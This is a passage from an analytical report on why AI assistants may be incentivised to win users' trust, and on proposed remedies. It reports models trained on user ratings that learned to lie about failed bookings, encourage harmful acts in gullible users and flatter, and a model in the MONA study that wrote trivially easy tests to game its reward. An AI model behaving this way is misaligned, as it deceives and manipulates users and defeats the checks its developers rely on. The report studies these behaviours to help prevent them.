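When a reply increases a user's trust and that trust leads to higher reward later, the effect shapes what the model learns only if training credits the earlier reply for the later reward. Suppose a developer collects separate exchanges and reinforces each reply according to its own rating. If flattery today brings a user back tomorrow more trusting, and the user rates tomorrow's reply higher as a result, that rating reinforces tomorrow's reply but not today's.

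*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how safe it is to rely on this. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learning system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. For example, a news recommender might score better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if it is present but the system behaves as though it were absent. An incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates with enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system actually does it. The path test checks only whether an incentive is present.

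One of their tests was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 on the current turn and raises it by 1 on the next. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with an ordinary learning algorithm almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents in large populations then often cooperated, even though the reward was the same.

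Selection over a longer period explains part of this, because learners that had invested in the future scored better when the algorithm compared them. But the agents cooperated even when the algorithm compared them after every turn. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. They found support for this in Q-learning without a population, which failed the test in three of five runs by cooperating 80–90% of the time.

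The same could happen with trust. An assistant that habitually flatters users will tend to talk to users it has flattered before. If those users give higher ratings, even an algorithm that evaluates each exchange separately will overestimate how good the flattering replies are.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and their loyalty, meaning how likely they were to use the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Loyalty here is close to retention, but the researchers wrote the rules for how users reacted, so the experiment is evidence about learning algorithms and doesn't show how strongly real users'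 loyalty would respond.

A developer can also bring long-term effects into short-term training by using a prediction of them as the reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic learns to predict future reward and an actor chooses the actions that the critic scores highly. Like the Q-learner described earlier, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the future. A company could do the same by training a model to predict, from a single reply, whether the user will come back, and using that prediction as the reward. Every training example would be one exchange long, but replies that win trust would score well if trust brings people back.

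### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what a language model learns when users' ratings are the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved acceptably in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and the researchers converted these into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations, generated new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

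In one scenario, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree strongly with any political view, however extreme.

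The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else appropriately. It still identified the 2% when their descriptions no longer suggested that they were gullible.

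Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Existing tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, would not have caught the problem either, because the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same as the original.

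These results show that a model can learn to exploit the link from ratings to reward even when very few users give ratings that reward harm. They are weaker evidence about trust as a means to reward, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the gullible users were already trusting when they arrived. The model learned to recognise and exploit trust it had not produced. In a diagram, this is an information link from the user's existing trust to the reply, and the reply does not need to increase trust. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than in the short ones.

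The study used simulated users, so it can't establish how often real people's ratings would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes this less important, because only a small minority would need to rate as the simulated users did.

The following year OpenAI used a similar reward in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

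In the two-reply example, weakening the main signal makes the assistant switch to ingratiation at a lower $w$. The assistant switches when $w$ exceeds a third of the credit for a solved task, so halving that credit lowers the threshold from $w = 1/3$ to $w = 1/6$, even though trust is worth no more than before.

OpenAI's account also describes something like the selection step in population-based training. Before releasing a model, the company runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives the new version to a small share of users and compares ratings, preferences between versions, and usage. The April update did well in this test, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A company that chooses between versions partly by usage favours whatever brings people back, even if training rewarded only single replies. This pressure is much weaker than in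 the experiments of Krueger and colleagues because the company has few versions to choose from.

The episode is good evidence that ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company did not report whether users trusted the model more, or whether trust raised their ratings. It said that memory of the user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

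In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would reward candour if users eventually discover that flattery has served them badly. If they don't, it would give the model longer to gain reward from their trust, as a higher $\gamma$ does in the two-session example.

### Whether sycophantic replies raise trust

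The studies so far don't show how replies affect real people's trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single AI reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

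The table gives the estimated increase from the sycophantic version, in points, with 95% confidence intervals. The scale runs from 0 to 7 for trust and from 1 to 7 for the other measures.

| Outcome | One reply (804 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's competence | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the AI's morality | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
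| Rated quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants gave the sycophantic version 6–9% higher trust scores and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the work in *Science* under the same title, with 2,405 participants across three experiments.

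Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, these results are strong evidence that the type of reply affects trust. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the extra trust was also miscalibrated, since online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in every dispute. Participants who got the sycophantic AI described it as objective or fair about as often as those who got the critical one. That casts doubt on OpenAI's hope that long-term satisfaction will correct flattery, although one conversation gives people little chance to find out that the advice was poor.

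These experiments compared a flattering AI with one that took the opposite side, so they can't show whether flattery gained trust or criticism lost it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In a second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants trusted the objective version less than the one without instructions, but they did not trust either sycophantic version significantly more.

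Part of the reason may be that the version without instructions was already quite sycophantic. On one set of questions it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. People placed less trust in the objective version even though it was the most accurate when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest gain in trust from extra flattery.

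These studies suggest that candour reduces trust, while flattery beyond what people already expect adds little. An instrumental control incentive depends only on the difference in how much trust replies produce, so a loss from candour creates one just as a gain from flattery would. If the incentive comes from candour's effect, though, rewarding trust might not make a model flatter more and more, but it would make it harder to train an existing model to be candid.

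There is much less evidence for the arrow from trust to reward. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies raised both trust and the intention to return, but they did not vary trust separately from the replies. People might have wanted to return because they enjoyed being told they were right, not because their trust had increased. The researchers also asked about intentions, which people may not act on.

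Another experiment suggests that warning labels can change how people see a sycophantic AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI without a label to the same AI with one of three warnings. The planned analysis counted a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out a reduction in influence of 0.15 standard deviations or more, a small effect. If people follow flattering advice even from an AI they doubt, an objective that rewards followed advice could encourage flattery without relying much on trust.

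## Honest help that works only if it is trusted

Rewarding ratings or return visits makes trust useful to an assistant in ways that its developer may not have wanted. But trust is also useful to an assistant with a perfectly good objective. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant only when the user's problem is actually solved. The assistant finds a faulty formula in a spreadsheet and explains how to correct it. The accounts come out right only if the user makes the correction, and the user makes it only if they believe the assistant. If $F$ is whether the user follows the advice and $S$ is whether the problem is solved, the diagram contains the path

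$$D \to T \to F \to S \to U,$$

so it permits an instrumental control incentive on trust. A good doctor is in the same position, because a prescription cures only the patients who take it. The coding assistant in the previous section avoided this only because a program graded its code before anyone decided whether to use it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what the students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. If an incentive to influence trust were enough to make an assistant objectionable, every adviser who wants their advice to work would be objectionable too.

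### Evidence or flattery

Suppose an assistant's advice is right 90% of the time, and the assistant cannot tell which 10% is wrong. If it shows users its evidence, they can check the advice against things they know and it does not, such as which customers have paid. They then follow 85% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. If it flatters them instead, they follow 90% of each. These numbers are invented, like those in the two-reply example.

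| | Evidence | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users follow, as a share of all advice | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Wrong advice that users follow, as a share of all advice | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Score counting successes only | 0.765 | 0.81 |
| Score subtracting 1 for each wrong piece of advice followed | 0.745 | 0.72 |

An assistant whose objective counts only successes will flatter users, because flattery gets some of them to accept good advice they would otherwise have turned down. If the objective also subtracts 1 each time a user follows mistaken advice, the assistant will show its evidence.

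Both assistants have an instrumental control incentive on trust. Presentation affects the outcome only by changing whether users believe the advice, so a reply given the other's effect on trust would also get the other's score. The flattering assistant's score would fall from 0.81 to 0.765, and the score of the one that shows evidence would fall from 0.745 to 0.72. Both assistants also cultivate trust, since each chooses its presentation for the belief it produces.

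Evidence beats flattery when the penalty for a mistake the user follows is above about 0.64. That threshold rises as the assistant gets more accurate, because users' ability to spot mistakes is worth less when there are fewer to spot. If the advice were right 95% of the time, a penalty of 1 would no longer be enough, and flattery would come out ahead by 0.81 to 0.80. A penalty that kept one model candid could therefore fail to stop a more accurate successor from flattering.

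### Splitting trust by route

An analyst could draw two causes of trust as separate nodes in the diagram, one for the evidence the user has seen and one for how flattered the user feels. The analyst would then object only to an incentive on the flattery node.

Applied literally, this does not separate the two assistants. Suppose that users who get neither evidence nor flattery follow 60% of all advice, and that users who get both follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong, because praise makes them less critical. If the flattering assistant's users did not feel flattered, its score would fall from 0.81 to 0.54. If the other assistant's users saw the evidence and also felt flattered, its score would fall from 0.745 to 0.73. Both scores change, so both assistants have an instrumental control incentive on flattery. But flattery raises the first assistant's score by 0.27 and lowers the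 second's by 0.015, so the split is useful only if the analyst also checks whether the score rises or falls.

It can also be hard to tell which route a reply is using. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that people judge AI systems by *trustworthiness cues*, such as interface features, documentation and the way a chatbot talks. People may examine a cue carefully or use it as a shortcut to a quick judgement. Liao and Sundar cite several studies in which technically sound explanations led people to trust an AI too much. If users took a list of sources as a sign of quality and never opened it, they would follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, and the list would work as flattery does in the example.

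Facts are also persuasive in their own right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites large experiments in which packing replies with facts changed people's minds more than personalising the replies or using a larger model did. An assistant that gains from being believed therefore has a reason to supply many facts, including ones it selects because they favour its advice. Liao and Sundar recommend guarding against deliberate deception with cues that are *expensive* for a system's makers to produce. But a language model can write a convincing list of reasons for bad advice with almost no effort, so few of the cues in its replies will be expensive in this sense.

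### Whether the trust is calibrated

Calibration avoids the problem of labelling routes, because it compares users' trust with the assistant's reliability regardless of how that trust arose. The result depends on whether we compare averages or individual cases. On average, the flattered users look perfectly calibrated, since they follow 90% of the advice and the advice is right 90% of the time. Users who see the evidence follow only 78.5% of the advice, so they seem to trust the assistant too little. A developer who compared overall trust with overall accuracy would conclude that flattery works better.

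The result is the opposite when measured case by case. Flattered users follow wrong advice exactly as often as right advice, while users who see the evidence are more than four times as likely to follow advice that is right. Flattery gives users no access to the patterns that distinguish the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to those patterns, rather than trusting its general performance, which supports the case-by-case reading.

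Calibration still leaves out motive, as it did with the two accounting assistants.

### What the trust is for

Trust may serve only to get the user to follow this advice, or it may also give the assistant more freedom later, such as permission to change the accounts without asking. These are separate paths from trust to utility in the diagram.

Suppose an assistant's objective still subtracts 1 for each mistake a user follows, but also adds $v$ each time a user follows its advice, because such users give it more freedom, which the objective rewards. Showing evidence now scores $0.745 + 0.785v$ and flattery scores $0.72 + 0.9v$, so the assistant switches to flattery when $v$ is above about 0.22. At $v = 0.1$ it still shows its evidence, and its users' trust is as well calibrated as before. It differs from an assistant with $v = 0$ only in having the path through later freedom.

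However, if we judged by purpose alone, we would clear the assistant that counts only successes, because it flatters people only so that they will solve their own problems.

Later freedom may also be good for the user. In the earlier two-session example, users who trusted the assistant brought it more tasks, and it solved most of them. It helps to specify what the user trusts the assistant to do. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in an AI is always trust in a particular contract, so an analyst can draw one node for trust in the assistant's formulas and another for trust in how it handles money. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes *competence trust*, which is trust that an assistant has the relevant skills, from *alignment trust*, which is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. A user who can check a formula needs little more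 than competence trust to use it. Giving the assistant the company's bank login requires alignment trust, because the user will not see most of what it does in the account. The worrying case is an assistant that earns competence trust with good evidence and is rewarded when users treat that trust as alignment trust.

### Definitions of manipulation and deception

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They measure incentives by the instrumental control incentive, but define it more loosely than this report does, counting any path from the agent's actions to its utility that passes through the variable. A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Incentives and intent don't distinguish the two assistants, because both have the incentive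 and both choose a presentation for its effect on users.

Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, fits the example better. Showing evidence works openly, while flattery presumably works less well on people who notice it. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, and gives the example of guilt trips, which can work even on people who recognise them. Covertness is also hard to measure because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

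Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm on which an action harms a person who would have been better off without it. Suppose that following wrong advice sets users back as much as following right advice benefits them. Whether flattery harms them then depends on the alternative. Users score 0.72 with flattery, which is better than the 0 they would have scored if the assistant had said nothing, but slightly worse than the 0.745 they would have scored if it had shown its evidence. Carroll and colleagues add that in realistic settings, deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences count as harmful will be politically contentious.

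Deception is a narrower idea. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward and others proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a proposition if

- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other has a false belief about the proposition, and
- it does not believe the proposition itself.

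Belief is defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false.

On this definition, neither assistant deceives users about its advice when the advice is wrong, because each would have given different advice if it had known better. The flattering assistant may, however, deceive users about their own work. If it praises every spreadsheet, its praise does not depend on the spreadsheet's quality, so it does not believe what it tells the user. But if it praises only good work, or is merely charming, it deceives nobody, and users follow its mistakes just as readily. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people can manipulate by telling the truth, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real plane crashes.

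In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) identify deception by comparing what a person does with what they would do if they could observe the truth directly, without considering belief or intention. In one example, an AI is trained to prevent nuclear launches and can deliver or withhold an intelligence report on whether another country is about to attack. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the AI delivers it. If an attack is less likely than not, the human would hold back without the report, so the AI withholds it, which counts as deception. In both cases the AI has the same objective and an incentive to influence the human, but it is truthful only in the first.

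Their standard of truthfulness is demanding, because users who could see which advice was right would follow all of it and none of the rest. Flattered users depart from this in 18% of cases, but users who see the evidence still depart from it in 15.5%, so an honest adviser with imperfect evidence also falls short. Ward and colleagues suggest refining the definition to distinguish between influence that comes from a control incentive and influence that is a side effect. That would not help here, because both assistants influence trust as a means to their objective.

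### Whether a causal criterion is enough

There is still a case for treating any incentive to control trust as a warning, whether or not the trust-building is legitimate. An analyst can look for the incentive before training begins, without first deciding what counts as legitimate influence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also asks how to judge influence when no identifiable human intention explains it, but the causal criterion does not depend on such an intention. A company that sells an assistant could also abuse a norm of legitimate influence, since it has every reason to decide that its own way of winning trust is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers cautiously count all intentional influence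 as manipulative.

Almost every useful assistant would set off this warning, and acting on it could make the assistant useless. Sahbane and colleagues built a small game in which one player sees a number and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The signal matters only if it affects the bet. In a tenth of the rounds, the first player gains more by misleading the second. When the researchers removed the first player's influence on the bet during training, it did not learn to deceive, but it learned nothing else either, because every signal earned the same.

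Some of the difference between evidence and flattery is causal. Suppose an experimenter secretly replaces right advice with wrong advice and changes nothing else. Users who see the evidence then follow 20% of the advice instead of 85%, while flattered users follow as much as before. An experimenter could run this test without having any opinion about flattery. It resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust, but applies to single pieces of advice instead of whole models.

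But causal facts cannot establish that this difference matters, or how large it must be to matter. If users lose only 0.5 when they follow a mistake, flattery leaves them better off on average (0.765 versus 0.755). Anyone who cares only about results should then prefer the flattering assistant. Akbulut and colleagues explain why others might not by separating *outcome harm*, which depends on what happens to a person, from *process harm*, which comes from bypassing or undermining the person's capacity to reason. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, even when the person ends up no worse off.

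Their experiments suggest that a model can use manipulative tactics more often without having a greater effect on people. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, investment or health. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and others read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of arguing for one side, and in one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, that instruction raised the share of replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, as rated by another language model. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or actions, so measuring only the effect on users would have missed the increase in manipulative tactics. In the health conversations, however, the version with the instruction reversed more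 people's preferences.

A norm also has to specify which kinds of influence are wrong, and careful people will disagree about that. After consulting experts in four fields, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics to look for, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, but not flattery. They also note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Our flattering assistant would probably escape that ban too.

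The incentive is therefore best used to find where an objective rewards trust. Someone must then decide which routes and purposes are acceptable, and an analyst can check the diagram for any others. Sometimes the user can decide. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths. Consent is less convincing when trust leads the user to check the assistant less, because the mistakes may harm other people. If a firm stops checking its accounts, its bank may lend money based on wrong figures without having agreed to that risk.

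## Removing the incentive, and the trust that grows anyway

When a developer finds a path through trust and decides it is unacceptable, the simplest remedy is to delete trust from the reward. This works for an explicit term such as $wT$, but not when the path runs through ratings or through the extra tasks that trusting users bring, because the reward then has no trust term to delete. For those cases, researchers have proposed ways of calculating the reward so that a reply gets no credit for its effect on trust. Users' trust may still rise with these methods, sometimes by as much as before.

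### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective is a training objective that ignores the part of a decision's effect that runs through a chosen variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, set out a general method for building one. A developer could apply it to trust in four steps:

1. Name trust as the variable that the assistant should not use as a means.
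2. Choose a baseline, which is the trust the user would have had under some default reply $\bar{d}$.
3. Score each possible reply by the utility it would bring if trust took its baseline value and everything else responded to the reply as usual.
4. Train the assistant to maximise this score.

In symbols, the score of reply $d$ is the expected value of a nested counterfactual,

$$\text{score}(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_{d,\,T_{\bar{d}}}\big].$$

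The baseline is the same whichever reply the assistant sends, so no path leads from the reply through trust to the score. The assistant therefore has no instrumental control incentive on trust by the graphical test.

The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate*, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They say a reward may be hard to specify because, for example, nobody can rank the variable's values, or because the law forbids rewarding it, as with the market price of an asset. Trust seems delicate too. A developer wants it to be high only where the assistant is reliable, which is hard to write into a reward, and flattery can easily raise it.

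In the two-reply example with $w = 0.5$, suppose the developer fixes trust at its starting value of 0.5 when scoring the replies. The candid reply then scores $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.05$ and the ingratiating reply scores $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. The assistant sends the candid reply, although the ingratiating one has the higher actual utility (1.15 against 1.10). The method changes only the score, so the user's real trust still rises to 0.6, but as a side effect that the assistant had no incentive to produce.

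Any other baseline would have given the same choice here, since trust only adds to the utility. The baseline matters more when a reply's success depends on how much the user trusts the AI. Suppose a thorough reply solves the task for 90% of trusting users but only 40% of wary ones, who give up on it halfway, while a quick fix works for 70% of both. If the developer sets the baseline probability of trust at 0.5, the thorough reply scores 0.65 and the AI chooses the quick fix, which scores 0.70. At a baseline of 0.8, the thorough reply scores 0.80 and the AI chooses it instead.

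Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline. The developer can freeze the variable at its current value, use a rule for how it tends to change on its own, or simulate how it would change under a default policy that people already consider trustworthy. They regard the last as the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the users.

Trust that builds over several exchanges creates a further difficulty. Suppose that solving a user's first task makes the user more trusting and also makes the second task easier. The score has to ignore the first effect and count the second. Calculating it requires the utility in a world where the second task is easier because the first was solved, but the user is only as trusting as they would have been if the first task had had its baseline outcome. No experiment can produce that world, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that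 experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond one time step. A developer can calculate these effects in a simulation, or estimate them with extra assumptions.

The method also has a drawback for assistants that can help only if people believe them. In the earlier comparison, evidence and flattery both worked entirely by changing whether users followed the advice. If the developer fixes the share who follow it at 60%, the rate for advice presented with neither, and following a mistake still subtracts 1, both presentations score $0.6 \times 0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.48$. The assistant then has no reason to flatter, but also no reason to show its evidence. It still has a reason to be right, because advice that was correct 95% of the time instead of 90% would score 0.54.

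### Experiments with an ice cream and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny simulated world, where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The push should also carry a penalty of 11, which the developer is assumed not to know how to write, so the agent's true score would be −1. An agent whose objective treats the person's position on the path as fixed has no incentive to push, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

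The researchers then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short way because the person was no longer blocking it. Its average reward rose to 1.43 and its average true score was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent responds to changes in the world without causing them on purpose.

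The same behaviour is less reassuring for trust, because an assistant trained this way can still observe how much a user trusts it and act on that. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to exploit users who were already gullible, and holding trust fixed in the score would not have removed that opportunity. If one reply raises a user's trust as a side effect, the assistant can also use that added trust in the next.

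The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training had given the recommender an incentive to change users' interests, so Farquhar and colleagues calculated the scores for that training as if the interests had stayed at a baseline. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues' earlier remedy, which moves each learner to a different group of users at every step, reduced the drift at first but eventually increased it.

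None of the baselines stopped the drift. By assumption, simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that picked articles at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed each user the same topics more often.

The variable most like trust in the experiment was users' loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues thought a recommender could properly build loyalty by giving good service, so they did not hold it fixed in the score, and it changed about as fast as before. Their results are evidence that the method can weaken an unwanted effect, but that evidence comes only from a simulation and concerns a variable other than trust.

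### Clicks that nobody makes

The recommender in Carey's thesis is a simpler case of the same idea. The developer rewards the clicks that users would have made if they had first seen posts that didn't change their opinions, rather than their actual clicks. The recommender still has an incentive to show posts people like, because those would earn hypothetical clicks, but it gains nothing from changing what people like.

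For an assistant trained on ratings, the equivalent would be the rating a user would have given if the reply had not changed their trust. Nobody can collect such a rating or record a hypothetical click, because real users respond with the opinions and trust they actually have.

Carey cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) for one set of assumptions that makes an estimate possible. Carroll and colleagues assume a known *choice model*, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item from a list. They also need records of past users interacting with a variety of recommenders. They train a neural network on these records to predict the preferences that, under the choice model, best explain what each user chose next. A developer can then use the network to simulate how the same users'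 preferences would change under a new recommender.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with users' true preferences only in simulation. Their network was trained on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, and it predicted preferences almost as well as a method that used an exact model of the users. The network also did reasonably well when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong.

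They then trained recommenders with a penalised objective. It rewarded actual engagement, but also scored the chosen items by two other sets of preferences, those the user started with and those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. The table shows the results when training and evaluation used the true simulated users. A short-sighted recommender maximises only immediate reward, while a long-sighted one also counts later reward.

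| Recommender | Actual engagement | Valued by starting preferences | Valued by preferences after random picks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting users to preferences that made their clicks more predictable. Judging by their original preferences, users would have found the items it showed them worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines.

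When the researchers trained on the learned network instead of the true users, the penalised recommender had a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network estimated these sums as 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but overestimated the sum for the unpenalised, manipulative recommender by a factor of about two. That would be a serious error for a developer deciding whether a system was safe enough to release.

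This penalty does less than a path-specific objective would. Actual engagement is still part of the reward, so the path through preferences remains. Users also choose items according to their influenced preferences, even where the objective scores those items using different preferences. The recommender therefore has an incentive to keep preferences near the baselines, whereas a path-specific objective would give it no incentive to steer them in any direction.

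Applying the method to trust would require a formula that predicts, from a user's level of trust, how they rate replies and whether they return or follow advice. Such a formula would be unreliable, since people sometimes follow advice from sources they say they trust less. The random baseline would not carry over either, because random articles roughly imitate having no recommender, while an assistant that gave random replies would soon lose all its users' trust.

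### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A developer can also leave trust in the reward and shorten the period over which it pays. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training credits each action only with the reward for that step, so nothing that happens later can reinforce it. To keep the system from being merely short-sighted, an overseer also judges how useful the action will be for the future and adds that judgement to the immediate reward. The system picks the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

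$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove from the causal influence diagram that such an agent has instrumental control incentives within the current step but none on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner also has them at every later step.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. The model trained with the new method earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did much better on tests the researchers had held back. The method didn't need extra information or a way to detect the easy tests, because the reward for the program could no longer reinforce the choice of tests.

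In the earlier two-session example, an assistant chose flattery because trusting users brought it more tasks later. With short-sighted training and no approval term, the first reply earns 0.8 if candid and 0.7 if flattering, so the assistant is candid. Adding an approval term can make flattery the better choice again. An overseer who expects trust to bring in useful work might credit it at its full value of 0.8, which would put the flattering reply ahead by 1.42 to 1.28. But the overseer could also refuse to credit trust won by flattery. A person then decides which kinds of trust to encourage, and may decide badly.

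Approval must also come from a prediction made without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depended on outcomes, the agent could again learn harmful multi-step plans. A company that trained its approval model on data about which users returned would run this risk.

Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that the method does not address replies that flatter the user to earn an immediate high rating, and that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. If the overseer is the user, this may well include an incentive to influence the user's trust. The method is therefore better suited to objectives that reward return visits or later tasks than to ratings. It may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the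 systems of early 2025, whose risks they thought too limited to justify that loss.

### Trust as a side effect

All of these methods remove a reason to influence trust. A small change to the two-reply example shows how much influence can remain. Suppose ingratiating replies also put users in a good mood, and users in a good mood describe their problem more fully. The extra information raises the ingratiating reply's probability of solving the task from 0.7 to 0.82.

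| | Candid | Ingratiating | Ingratiating, with fuller information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the task is solved | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Score with trust fixed at 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
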